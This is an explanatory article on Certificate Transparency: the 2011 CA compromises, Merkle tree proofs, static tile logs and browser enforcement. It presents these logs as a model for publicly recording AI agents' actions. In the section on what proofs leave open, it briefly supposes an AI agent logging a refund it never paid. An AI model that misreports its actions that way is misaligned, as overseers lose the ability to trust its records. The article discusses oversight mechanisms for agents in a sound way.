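# Certificate Transparency and other public logs as models for recording the actions of AI agents

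## Certificate authorities, the 2011 compromises and the idea of a public log

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Two Google engineers proposed it in November 2011, after intruders had obtained false certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and other large sites. Anyone can read the logs, and an operator who removes or alters an entry leaves evidence. Domain owners can therefore find out when someone has issued a certificate for their domain without permission. Other projects have since adapted the design to software signatures, device firmware and the keys of encrypted messaging users.

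People now ask whether the same design could record the actions of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending messages, changing files or making purchases for a person or organisation. The company that runs an agent often holds the only record of the agent's actions, and outsiders have to trust that record. Website owners had to trust the companies that issue certificates in much the same way.

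### What a certificate does

A browser that opens a site over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, needs the site's public key to set up a secure connection. If the browser accepts the wrong key, encryption does not protect the user, because someone who controls the network between the user and the site can substitute their own key, read everything the user sends and pass it on to the real site undetected. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and certificates exist to stop it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates.

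Certificates depend on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of SHA-256, the function that Certificate Transparency uses. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. To make a digital signature, the signer computes it from the message with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the message is true, so if an intruder gets a CA's systems to sign a false statement, the signature is still valid.

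When the connection opens, the server sends its certificate. The browser checks that the domain name matches the address, that the certificate has not expired, and that the signature leads back, often through intermediate certificates, to a CA on the browser's built-in list. It also checks that the server holds the private key that matches the certificate. If all these checks pass, the page loads without a warning.

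The weak point was the browsers' built-in list of trusted CAs. It had grown to several hundred, as the Google engineer Ben Laurie wrote in *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article for the magazine acmqueue, and any CA on it could vouch for any domain name. A company in the Netherlands could sign a certificate for google.com even if Google had never been its customer, and browsers everywhere would accept it. Google would have no way of knowing, because the false certificate passed only between the attacker's server and the victim's browser. Clark and van Oorschot noted in *SoK*, a 2013 survey of HTTPS and its problems, that the number of trusted CAs had multiplied while CAs had become less careful with ordinary certificates.

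### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo, a large CA, delegated some of its checks on applicants to partner companies called registration authorities. An attacker obtained the username and password of one such partner in southern Europe, according to *The Recent RA Compromise* (Hallam-Baker, 2011), a post on Comodo's blog. On the evening of 15 March the attacker logged in and ordered certificates, and Comodo's systems issued nine of them within two hours. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists three for login.yahoo.com and one each for mail.google.com, www.google.com, login.skype.com, login.live.com and addons.mozilla.org, the site from which Firefox users download extensions. The ninth carried the name "global trustee", which is not a domain name. The attacker obtained all nine without reaching Comodo's own signing keys.

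Comodo caught the orders in an internal check within hours and revoked all nine certificates, declaring them invalid before their expiry date. It had seen only one in use, on a server in Iran. Most of the attacker's traffic also came from Iran, and Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, though Hallam-Baker acknowledged that someone might have planted misleading evidence.

Revocation gave limited protection. A browser checked whether a certificate had been revoked by querying a server that the CA ran, but Firefox did not by default require an answer, so an attacker who controlled the network could defeat the check by blocking the query. Mozilla therefore added the serial numbers of the bad certificates to Firefox itself and shipped the update on 22 March. It told the public nothing until then, which it called the wrong decision in *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011). Mozilla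 had also considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo altogether, but this might have broken a significant part of the legitimate web. The whole response depended on Comodo noticing the fraud and choosing to report it.

### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for government services, noticed its intruder too, but did not tell the browser makers. The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (2012) by Fox-IT, a security company that investigated the breach for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, had moved through the internal network to the certificate-issuing machines by 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July a routine check showed that the certificates on the servers did not match the office records. DigiNotar revoked the false ones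 it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the incident. In *DigiNotar Compromise* (2011), a member of Mozilla's response team counted 247 false certificates from the details available at the start of September. Fox-IT eventually identified 531, under 53 different names, and did not consider the list complete.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for every address under google.com. From 4 August someone used it on a very large scale to intercept connections to Google. The evidence comes from DigiNotar's revocation server, which victims' browsers queried about the certificate. The server reported it as valid 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses, because DigiNotar had no record of the certificate and the standard response for an unknown serial number was "good". About 95 per cent of the queries came from Iran, and most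 of the rest seem to have come through proxies and similar services that disguise a user's location. Fox-IT warned that the count of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several users can share one address and some older browsers sent no queries. The attacker could probably read victims' Gmail and use it to reset their passwords on other services.

The discovery was largely due to luck. Google had built a list of the correct keys for its own sites into its Chrome browser, a technique called key pinning. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran saw Chrome refuse the connection and posted the warning on a Google support forum. No other browser had this check, and Chrome had it for very few sites. "If this had been Yahoo, we wouldn't know it," Tori Egherman of the human rights group Arseh Sevom told reporters for Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran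 Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011). The headline's two months are counted roughly from when the certificate was issued; in Fox-IT's data, the mass interception lasted a little under four weeks.

The investigators could not then establish what else the intruder had issued. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates and had tampered with the log files stored on them, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not show that a false certificate had not been issued. A false certificate might also match a real one in every respect that a browser checks except the key. Nobody could rely on any DigiNotar certificate after that. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, most browser makers that had not already done so followed, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. Laurie reports that, because of the withdrawal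 of trust, people in the Netherlands could not for a time buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market.

### The rival remedies

Several groups were by then proposing repairs, and Laurie judged them by what a browser maker could deploy. A remedy had to work for every site and be introduced gradually. It could not slow page loading or leave the decision to users, and it should not add another party that everyone had to trust. Laurie was comparing the proposals with his own design, so his judgments deserve some caution, but most of the faults he lists follow from how the schemes work.

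Key pinning had just proved effective in Iran. In the general version, any site could announce which keys or CAs were correct for it, and browsers would reject all others until the announcement expired. An owner who lost the key before then would lock all visitors out of the site. A short expiry time limits the damage but also gives little protection. Pins built into the browser, like Google's, avoid part of this problem, but every site owner has to apply to the browser's maker for one.

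Perspectives and Convergence relied on notaries, servers that checked sites from many points on the internet and recorded the certificates they received. A browser that received an unfamiliar certificate could query the notaries. If none of them had seen it, the user might be under attack, or the site might have just renewed its certificate. The query also took time and sometimes failed. According to SecurityWeek, Convergence had trouble with the login pages of hotel and airport networks, large sites that spread their traffic over many servers gave the notaries inconsistent results, and few organisations had a reason to run a notary.

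The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed Sovereign Keys, the scheme closest to what Google built. A domain's owner would enter a long-lived key in a public append-only list, and browsers would refuse any connection that this key had not endorsed. Boing Boing's *What do we do about untrustworthy Certificate Authorities?* (2012) presents Sovereign Keys alongside Certificate Transparency, because both use hashes to make a list that readers can verify without trusting whoever keeps it. Unlike Certificate Transparency, the scheme would have blocked a false certificate outright, but it would have given every owner another key that they must never lose.

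### The proposal for public logs

Less than three months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed making it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. Every public certificate would go into a log that anyone could read, and browsers would eventually refuse certificates that came without proof of logging. Laurie and Langley wrote the full specification with Emilia Kasper, a colleague at Google. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it in June 2013 as RFC 6962, with experimental status, and published a revised version in 2021.

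Certificate Transparency is designed to make mis-issuance visible afterwards, not to prevent it. (Mis-issuance means issuing a certificate that the domain's owner did not authorise or that breaks the issuing rules.) A log will accept a false certificate if a recognised CA stands behind it. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency* that proof of logging means only that the owner has had, or will soon have, a chance to notice the certificate, and that the owner may not have looked and the CA may refuse to revoke it.

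Laurie's later article mentions a stricter design, in which a certificate would work only after monitors had seen it and had time to object. The CAs would not accept even the much shorter wait for a log to add the entry, which could last hours or days if a server failed. Logging certificates without judging them also has advantages, since the log's operator does not have to decide who owns a domain and revocation stays with the CAs.

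Laurie and Langley considered what a dishonest CA could still do. Browsers would reject a false certificate that was not in the logs. If the CA logged it, browsers would accept it, but the domain's owner could see it and demand its revocation. The CA's remaining option would be to collude with a log's operator, who would vouch for the certificate but never publish it. Some users would be deceived until someone compared the operator's signed statement with the public log. Browser makers would then drop the log.

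Under such a rule, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to log the Google certificate in order to use it, and Google's staff could have found it in July instead of reading about it on a forum at the end of August. Wiping DigiNotar's servers would not have removed the entry, because someone else would have held the log. The rule would have helped less at Comodo, which revoked its nine certificates within hours. There, the main benefit would have been that the affected companies and the public did not have to wait for Comodo and Mozilla to tell them. All of this assumes that site owners watch the log, which Google would have done but many small sites would not.

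### One certificate's path through the system

Suppose a bookshop, the *domain owner*, wants a certificate for its domain name. It applies to a *CA*, which checks that the shop controls the domain and prepares the certificate.

Before issuing the certificate, the CA sends a signed draft to one or more *logs*. A log is a public append-only list on a server, and browser makers, CAs or anyone else with the means can run one. The log's software checks only that the draft leads back to a CA on its accepted list, which keeps out junk. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The CA puts the SCT into the finished certificate, which the bookshop installs on its server.

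A customer's *browser* receives the certificate and checks the CA's signature, as before, and also the log's signature on the SCT. It refuses the connection if there is no valid SCT. The browser does not contact the log during these checks, so the page doesn't load more slowly.

Within the promised time, the log's software adds the certificate to a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that commits the operator to everything in the list. A *monitor* downloads each new entry and looks for certificates that should not exist. Large companies can run their own monitors, and smaller site owners can subscribe to one. If a monitor alerts the bookshop to a certificate it never ordered, the bookshop can demand that the issuing CA revoke it.

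The *auditor* checks the log itself, not whether certificates are proper. It takes an SCT that a browser has received and requests proof that the entry is in the tree. It also compares the log's signed summaries over time to check that no entry has been removed. One program may act as both monitor and auditor, or a browser may do the auditing itself. Because the operator signs the SCT, anyone can use it to show that the operator broke its promise to add the entry if the entry is still missing after the deadline.

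## How a log proves its contents and its history

A Merkle tree lets readers check whether a log's operator has removed any certificates, using about a kilobyte of data. If the operator published only a signed list, readers would have to download the whole list again and compare it with an earlier copy. Many logs hold more than two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck, the publisher of a newsletter on web encryption, so few readers would do this.

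### Building the tree

The standard by Laurie and colleagues starts from the log's entries, in the order in which the log added them. An entry is a certificate, or the signed draft of one, together with the time on its SCT. The log's software first turns each entry into a leaf hash:

leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)

It then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs:

node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

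The sign || joins two strings of bytes end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. The software pairs the node hashes in the same way, layer by layer, until one hash remains, called the top hash. The top hash depends on every entry, so changing one letter in one certificate changes it.

The number of entries is rarely a power of two, so the tree is usually lopsided. The left branch holds as many entries as the largest power of two smaller than the total, the right branch holds the rest, and the same rule applies inside each branch. The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree, so anyone who knows that number knows which hashes to combine and in what order.

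Leaf hash inputs start with 0x00 and node hash inputs with 0x01, so the two calculations never have the same input. Without these prefixes, a node hash would be the hash of 64 bytes, its two child hashes. A dishonest operator could present those 64 bytes as an entry. The entry's leaf hash would equal the node hash, so the operator could "prove" that the log contained an entry nobody had submitted. A browser would hardly mistake 64 random-looking bytes for a certificate anyway, but a log of free-form records might not have that extra protection.

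### A log with seven entries

The standard works through a tree with seven entries, here called E0 to E6. The letters stand for hashes:

```
                 top
              /       \
            k           l
          /   \        /  \
        g       h     i     j
       / \     / \   / \    |
      a   b   c   d e   f   |
      |   |   |   | |   |   |
      E0  E1  E2 E3 E4  E5  E6
```

Here, a is the leaf hash of E0, g is the node hash of a and b, and so on. E6 has no neighbour, so its leaf hash j is paired with i at a higher level.

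The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the current time. This signed statement is called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head in the 2013 standard. It fits in a few lines of text and is all a reader has to keep.

Suppose an auditor has the entry E0 and a checkpoint for the seven-entry tree, and wants to know whether E0 is in it. The log's inclusion proof consists of three hashes: b, h and l. The auditor then does the following:

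1. Hash E0 to get a.
2. Combine a with b to get g.
3. Combine g with h to get k.
4. Combine k with l to get a top hash, and compare it with the one in the checkpoint.

If the two match, E0 is in the tree. To fake a match for a missing entry, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The auditor uses a consistency proof to compare two checkpoints. Suppose the auditor had kept a checkpoint from when the log had three entries. The tree then had g on the left and c on the right, so its top hash was the node hash of g and c. The consistency proof from size three to size seven is c, d, g and l. The auditor combines g with c and checks that the result equals the old top hash. The auditor then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the new top hash, and checks that it matches the new checkpoint.

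The proof works because g and c appear in both calculations. If the operator had replaced E1 after signing the old checkpoint, b would have changed, and so would g. Neither the old g nor the new one would then produce both top hashes. The remaining hashes, d and l, cover only entries added after that checkpoint.

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash per layer, and doubling the number of entries adds one layer. A billion is slightly less than 2 to the power of 30, so 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, are enough to prove inclusion among a billion entries. A consistency proof for a tree of that size needs at most 31 hashes. A monitor that keeps a copy of every entry doesn't need proofs, because it can rebuild the tree and compare its top hash with the operator's.

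### What the proofs leave open

An inclusion proof shows that a particular string of bytes is at a particular position in the list the operator committed to by signing a checkpoint. A consistency proof shows that a later list begins with all the entries of an earlier one, in the same order.

Neither proof shows whether an entry is true, because the calculation treats the entry only as bytes. If logged, DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have had a valid inclusion proof, and so would an AI agent's record of a refund it never paid.

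The tree also allows no short proof that an entry is absent, because entries are sorted by order of arrival, not by name. To confirm that a log holds no certificate for a domain, someone has to read the whole log. Even then, the domain may have certificates that nobody submitted to that log.

Two readers with valid proofs may still be looking at different trees. An operator could create this situation, called a split view, by keeping two lists, signing checkpoints for both and giving each reader proofs that match only one of them. Two conflicting checkpoints signed by the operator would expose the split view, but someone has to obtain both.

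A top hash commits the operator to the log's entries but does not contain them. If the operator stops providing entries, readers still have a checkpoint but cannot examine the entries it covers. Under the standard, monitors should treat a long failure to provide new entries as misbehaviour.

These protections work only if people's software runs the checks. In the summer of 2025, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who designed the newer type of log described below, reviewed two new programs for reading logs. He reported in *The names tiles Static CT API extension* (2025) that neither program verified the checkpoint's signature or checked that the entries were in the tree. The programs only collected domain names, and he guessed that similar programs might account for most of the reads that logs serve.

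### From database queries to static files

When a reader asks a log built to the 2013 standard for the proof for one certificate in a tree of a given size, the server looks up the necessary hashes and returns them. Many of these logs run on Trillian, software that Google released in 2016. Trillian puts new entries in a queue, and a separate process merges them into the tree at intervals, as System Transparency's *Trillian log sequencing* describes. The log returns the SCT before the merge, which must happen within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours.

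Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues most of the web's public certificates, ran logs of this type for years and found them increasingly hard to maintain. By 2025 it was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). It had divided its logs into shards, separate logs that each cover six months, but each shard still took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a relational database. One test log failed when its MySQL database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes. Readers repeatedly overloaded the databases by trying to download everything. Let's Encrypt could limit the rate of requests, but monitors would then take longer to find a bad certificate. Logs had also missed their merge deadlines, and browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses one.

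In November 2023, Valsorda proposed a different way of storing and serving the same tree, and wrote a program called Sunlight to do it, with Let's Encrypt's support. The reading side of the design became a C2SP specification, *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, usually shortened to Static CT API. CAs submit certificates to such a log as before and get ordinary SCTs back. The hashes and signatures are the same as in 2013, but readers download files and compute the proofs themselves.

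The files are called tiles. A full tile contains 256 hashes and so has 8,192 bytes. At level 0 these are leaf hashes. Eight rounds of pairing reduce 256 hashes to one, and that one hash goes into a tile at level 1, where it stands for the whole tile below. The operator does not store the layers in between, because readers can recompute them. The specification gives a tree of 70,000 entries as an example:

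| Level | Entries covered by each hash | Full tiles | Hashes in the partial tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 273 | 112 |
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 65,536 | none | 1 |

The certificates themselves are in a parallel set of files, up to 256 to a file, which operators can compress.

Because the log is append-only, a full tile never changes. A partial tile has its width in its file name, so when the log grows, the operator publishes a new file instead of changing the old one. The checkpoint is the only file whose contents change while its address stays the same. An ordinary web server, a cloud storage service or a network of caches can therefore serve the same tile to thousands of readers. Caching did little for the older logs, where every certificate had a different proof. Readers do not need to trust the cache, because they recompute the hashes up to a top hash that the operator has signed.

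The drawback of tiles is that readers download more data for each proof. In *The Sunlight CT log*, Valsorda (2023) calculated that a proof in a log of 33 billion entries would take up to five tiles, or 40 kilobytes, compared with just over one kilobyte for the hashes alone. This makes little difference to monitors, which download the whole tree anyway.

### Closing the merge delay

Adding entries to a tree requires only the hashes along its right-hand edge, and Sunlight keeps these in memory. It collects new submissions for a second, adds them to the tree as a batch, uploads the new tiles and signs a new checkpoint before returning the SCTs. A submission takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most, according to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024). Because the entry is already in the log when the SCT is returned, the operator has no later deadline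 for adding it. The SCT also includes the entry's position in the log, which an auditor can use to fetch the right tile without asking the server to search for the certificate.

Chrome and Apple allow static logs a merge delay of up to one minute. Writing for Chrome's team in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) explained that other log software could assign an entry's position before publishing the tiles, and that caches take time to update.

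Sunlight also guards against operator mistakes. Before publishing a checkpoint, Sunlight writes it to a small database, which accepts it only if the stored checkpoint is still the one Sunlight built on. Without this check, two copies of the server running at once, or a server restored from an old backup, could sign two different continuations of the same log.

The drawback of this design is that one server accepts all submissions, so the log can't take new entries if that server fails. Valsorda considered this acceptable because browser makers require only 99 per cent uptime and CAs can turn to other logs. Ben Laurie, replying to the 2024 announcement, liked the design but thought that lower availability should probably mean more SCTs per certificate. He also warned that several logs could go down together if they depended on the same storage provider. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt answered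 that existing logs already shared Amazon's services, and that monitors could still read a static log while its submission server was down. On the number of SCTs, Valsorda made the stronger argument in his reply, which was that a certificate needs spare SCTs when browsers stop trusting a log, and a short submission outage does not cause that.

Google's Trillian team has built a successor to Trillian called Tessera (originally Trillian Tessera), a software library for tiled logs of any kind of data. TesseraCT is the version for certificates. Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* says it can run on one server, where the old software needed three, or on several for better availability. In the developers' tests, it accepted 1,700 submissions a second on Google's cloud and up to 10,000 a second on a local machine, while existing logs were receiving about 300 a second.

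### What a log costs

Let's Encrypt's older logs cost it nearly seven figures a year in cloud services, which Aas blamed mainly on the relational databases. In his design document, Valsorda estimated that the submission side of a Sunlight log would cost $4,000 a year. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports his later estimate of about $10,000 a year for all of Tuscolo, a log he runs on a single server.

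Static files probably do not explain all of this hundredfold difference. MerkleMap, a monitoring service that refused to support the new interface, calculates in its protest *Static Certificate Transparency* that 20 terabytes of database storage would cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price. It puts a reasonable total at no more than $200,000 on Amazon, or less than $20,000 on dedicated machines. Let's Encrypt gave no itemised bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much it could have saved by keeping the old design and leaving the cloud. But MerkleMap's storage figure omits the fast disks and large memory that Let's Encrypt needed to serve its readers, who put the most strain on its databases.

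On 1 November 2026, Tuscolo held 1.47 billion entries in 1.22 tebibytes, about 900 bytes per entry after compression, according to *Tuscolo CT log*, the live status page of Valsorda's company, Geomys. It had added 14.5 million entries in the previous 24 hours. In early June, it held 382 million and was adding 1.9 million a day. Geomys also counted 2,833 programs reading the log in November, downloading a combined 1.44 gigabits a second, which is equivalent to the whole log more than ten times a day. The $10,000 estimate predates this growth, but it suggests that a small organisation can afford to store the entries and has to plan for bandwidth instead.

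### Which logs had moved by late 2026

Chrome began to accept applications from static logs in April 2025. At first it still required every certificate to have at least one SCT from an older log, in case the new software failed. The program Cloudflare had written for its static logs did fail, and Cloudflare withdrew its first set in July 2025 after Chrome's team found tiles missing, according to *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025). By November 2025 Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, and *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping the requirement for an SCT from an older log.

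Let's Encrypt has moved completely to static logs. It stopped adding to its older Oak logs in December 2025 and planned to shut them down after the end of February 2026. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only static logs. On 27 March 2026, Let's Encrypt also began to prefer SCTs from static logs for its own certificates, using its own logs and those of Geomys and IPng, a Swiss network operator.

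Other large CAs were slower to adopt static logs. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, Valsorda (2026) found in April that Google Trust Services, Sectigo, GoDaddy and DigiCert still got their SCTs mainly from logs run by Google, DigiCert, Sectigo and Cloudflare, and that most or all of those logs were of the older type. Google Trust Services replied that it expected to start using static logs in the second half of the year. Sectigo's Rob Stradling pointed out that Apple still required one SCT from an older log, so CAs could not yet stop using older logs.

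Google was running both static and older logs in the second half of 2026. Its static log ParcelYard2027h2 had qualified for Chrome but held only 2,580 certificates, while its older Argon logs remained in use, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Google 'ParcelYard2027h2' log*. DigiCert also still had older logs, and in June it had to postpone closing some of them because its request limits were so strict that Valsorda could not copy the entries in time. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, agreed to raise the limit to five requests a second per server.

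## How browsers compel certificate authorities to log

CAs log their certificates because Chrome, Safari and Firefox refuse to connect to a site whose certificate lacks SCTs. A log's Merkle tree protects the entries it already holds, but gives nobody a reason to submit new ones. A public log of AI agents' actions would also need a party with the power to enforce submission. Otherwise, the companies that run the agents could choose which actions to submit.

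### From precertificate to final certificate

Most sites receive their SCTs inside the certificate itself, so their owners don't have to install anything extra. This creates a circular problem. The log's signature has to cover the certificate's contents, but the CA cannot finish the certificate until it has the log's signature. The precertificate, the signed draft mentioned earlier, solves this. Under the standard by Laurie and colleagues, the process has six steps:

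1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and assembles the certificate's contents, such as the domain name, the public key and the expiry date.
2. It adds a "poison extension", a field that holds no information but has the label "critical". Browsers must reject a certificate with a critical field they do not recognise, so nobody can use the precertificate on a website. The CA then signs it.
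3. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the intermediate certificates that link it to a root CA. Each log's software checks this chain and stores it, so that the CA cannot later avoid blame.
4. The log's software removes the poison extension and the CA's signature, adds a hash of the CA's public key, and signs the result together with the current time. The log returns this signature, the time and its own identifier as the SCT.
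5. The CA replaces the poison extension with the SCTs from all the logs and signs the final certificate.
6. The browser takes the SCTs back out, which leaves the contents that the logs signed. It checks each signature with the log's public key, which it has from a list supplied by the browser's maker, and rejects any SCT dated in the future.

The standard treats a mis-issued precertificate as seriously as a mis-issued certificate. Under *Precertificate Profile*, part of the industry's common rules, a signed precertificate can also count as evidence that the matching certificate exists. Without this rule, a CA could answer a complaint by saying it had never issued the final certificate.

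The browser's check is quick. Half of Chrome's SCT checks in September 2018 took 1.1 milliseconds or less, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019).

A site's server can also send SCTs separately when the connection opens. Almost half the SCTs that Chrome received in early 2018 came this way, mainly from a few large organisations that wanted to send SCTs only to browsers that used them. A third route, through the CA's signed statement that a certificate has not been revoked, carried only 0.01 per cent, and Chrome dropped it in version 148.

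### Why browsers accept a promise

The designers settled for SCTs, which are only promises of inclusion, because waiting for inclusion proofs would have delayed new certificates. If a log published one new tree a day, a CA would wait 12 hours on average for a proof, according to Eric Rescorla, formerly of Mozilla, in the Educated Guesswork blog post *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). CAs issue certificates in seconds, and a site whose certificate has just expired can't stay offline for half a day.

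The browser could ask for the proof later, but this would reveal to the log's operator which site the user had visited. The site's server could fetch the proof and pass it on, but that would require updating the servers, and none of the proposals for doing so caught on. Newer logs such as Sunlight add the entry before returning the SCT. This helps when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can still sign an SCT for an entry it never publishes.

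A dishonest CA could still collude with log operators, as Laurie and Langley had foreseen, but it now needs the help of at least two because browsers require at least two SCTs. Laurie and colleagues say that a false certificate can stay hidden for at most the maximum merge delay, but they assume that the log works correctly. Even if browsers demanded proofs for all but the newest certificates, the attack would still work, because the colluding parties choose the dates and can make the certificate look new. Chrome checks a small sample of SCTs afterwards, which may reveal the fraud but does not prevent the connection.

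Rescorla concluded that browsers use SCTs as countersignatures, signatures by a second party that has seen the document, and that the Merkle trees add cost and complexity for little benefit. Dana Keeler, a Mozilla engineer, did not fundamentally disagree when Mozilla began to enforce Certificate Transparency in 2025. In the discussion under *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, Keeler (2025) wrote that Firefox can verify SCTs as countersignatures. Pierre Barre, who had written a log program, replied there that the trees still give everyone else a verifiable record. He also suggested that logs check one another's entries. If browsers trusted six logs and required two SCTs, attackers who got both from dishonest logs would have to keep the false certificate away from the four honest logs indefinitely.

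Countersignatures alone would have been enough to expose the false Google certificate issued by the DigiNotar intruder, who controlled the CA's servers but no logs. Honest log operators would have signed the certificate and then published it. The Merkle tree matters if an operator is dishonest, or if someone later pressures an honest one to delete an entry.

### Enforcement in stages

Chrome began with a mild penalty. For an extended-validation certificate, the CA also checks the owner's legal identity, and Chrome used to show the owner's name beside the address. From early 2015, Chrome stopped showing the name if the certificate lacked SCTs, but it still loaded the page. Google had announced the rule in September 2013, but most CAs didn't start embedding SCTs in these certificates until the month before the deadline. Chrome exempted older certificates that were already in the logs.

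In 2016 Chrome began blocking unlogged new certificates from Symantec, a CA with a record of mis-issuance. Since late July 2018 it has blocked any public certificate issued after 30 April 2018 that does not meet its SCT rules. Apple followed for certificates issued from 15 October 2018, according to DigiCert (2018). Firefox began enforcing the requirement on desktop only with version 135, in February 2025. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) lists enforcement on Android from version 145, released in November 2025. However, a user soon reported, in *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, that this version still loaded a test site that sent no SCTs.

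Stark and colleagues studied whether Chrome's enforcement had broken websites. Six of the eight authors worked at Google, which gave the team access to Chrome usage data. They combined this data with certificate error reports from users who had agreed to send them, records from Google's web crawler, and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63 per cent of Chrome's HTTPS connections met its SCT rules, although most were not yet required to. In the week ending 2 September, after the general requirement had taken effect, the rules applied to 42.6 per cent of connections, and 99.5 per cent of those complied. The failures were about 0.2 per cent of all connections. The ten sites that caused the most errors sent no SCTs, and eight of them were government sites.

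The study attributes this low failure rate partly to how few organisations had to act. A CA or a large hosting company could add SCTs for all its customers, whereas key pinning required work from every site owner. Cloudflare, which logged every certificate it served, accounted for 42 per cent of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. Enforcing the requirement in stages also exposed faults while they affected few people. In 2016, for instance, several popular sites stopped working because they had chosen a Symantec option, meant for private internal domains, that removed full domain names from the logged entries.

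In the September data, users clicked through 49 per cent of the warnings about missing or inadequate SCTs, compared with 28 per cent of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. This suggests that warnings offer limited protection. Even blocking a page outright does little if another browser will load it, and in 19 per cent of the forum threads, users mentioned that the site worked in another browser. The forum sample is small, however, and many of its threads came from a Chrome bug that produced false warnings.

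Problems reappeared on 21 April 2021, when Apple began requiring three SCTs instead of two for certificates valid for more than 180 days, a change it had announced months in advance. Two days later GlobalSign, a CA, learned that some of its new certificates had only two SCTs and were causing connections to fail, according to its *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021). Hardenize, a company that tests websites' security settings, found other CAs making the same mistake, most often GoDaddy, according to its *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update*. By 2025 CAs had years of practice meeting the requirements of two browsers, and Keeler expected that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari would need no changes for Firefox.

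### The current rules

Chrome and Apple both require two SCTs, from different logs, for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three for one with a longer lifetime. The SCTs must come from at least two operators. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* states this directly, while Apple counts at most one SCT per operator for the shorter certificates and two for the longer ones. Wilson (2021) noted in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* that Apple's software would not enforce this limit at first. Keeler describes Firefox's requirement as essentially two SCTs.

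At least one embedded SCT must come from a log that Chrome still accepts at the time of the check. The others may come from logs that have since been retired, if they were issued before the retirement. A site can therefore keep its certificate when one of its logs closes.

Chrome will not accept an unlogged certificate, but Google does not treat it as mis-issued, and a CA may issue one without breaking the rules of Chrome's CA programme. However, Chrome stops enforcing the SCT rules if it has not received an updated list of logs for 70 days, because an old copy would otherwise reject valid certificates from logs added since its last update. These outdated browsers therefore lose the protection. Firefox has the same time limit, while Apple's published policy mentions none, as Tong (2026) observed in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*.

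### Who sets the rules

Each browser maker has a root programme, a set of rules for deciding which CAs to trust. Google and Apple also decide which logs count. Google tests each log before and after Chrome accepts it, and asks the operator to accept certificates from Google's test CA so that Google can measure how quickly entries appear. Apple accepts logs separately, and CAs have to wait at least 74 days after it accepts a log before they can rely on that log's SCTs. Apple took its first list of logs from Chrome in 2018, and Firefox still derives its list from Google's.

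Google had even more influence until April 2022, because Chrome required every certificate to have an SCT from a log run by Google. Ristić (2022) explains in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that few others operated logs in the early years. Google dropped the rule after Chrome began checking samples of SCTs.

CAs vote in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of CAs and software makers that sets common rules for issuing certificates. A proposal needs two thirds of the CA votes cast and a majority of the browser makers' votes cast, so either side can block it. Votes on certificate lifetimes show how the balance between them has changed. In *Ballot 185* (2017), CAs voted 24 to 1 against shorter lifetimes, and browser makers split two to two. The Forum voted on the question again in *Ballot SC22* (2019). According to Hardenize, Apple then initiated the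 398-day limit that applied from 2020. A browser maker can impose such a limit without the Forum's agreement because its software can reject any certificate that exceeds the limit.

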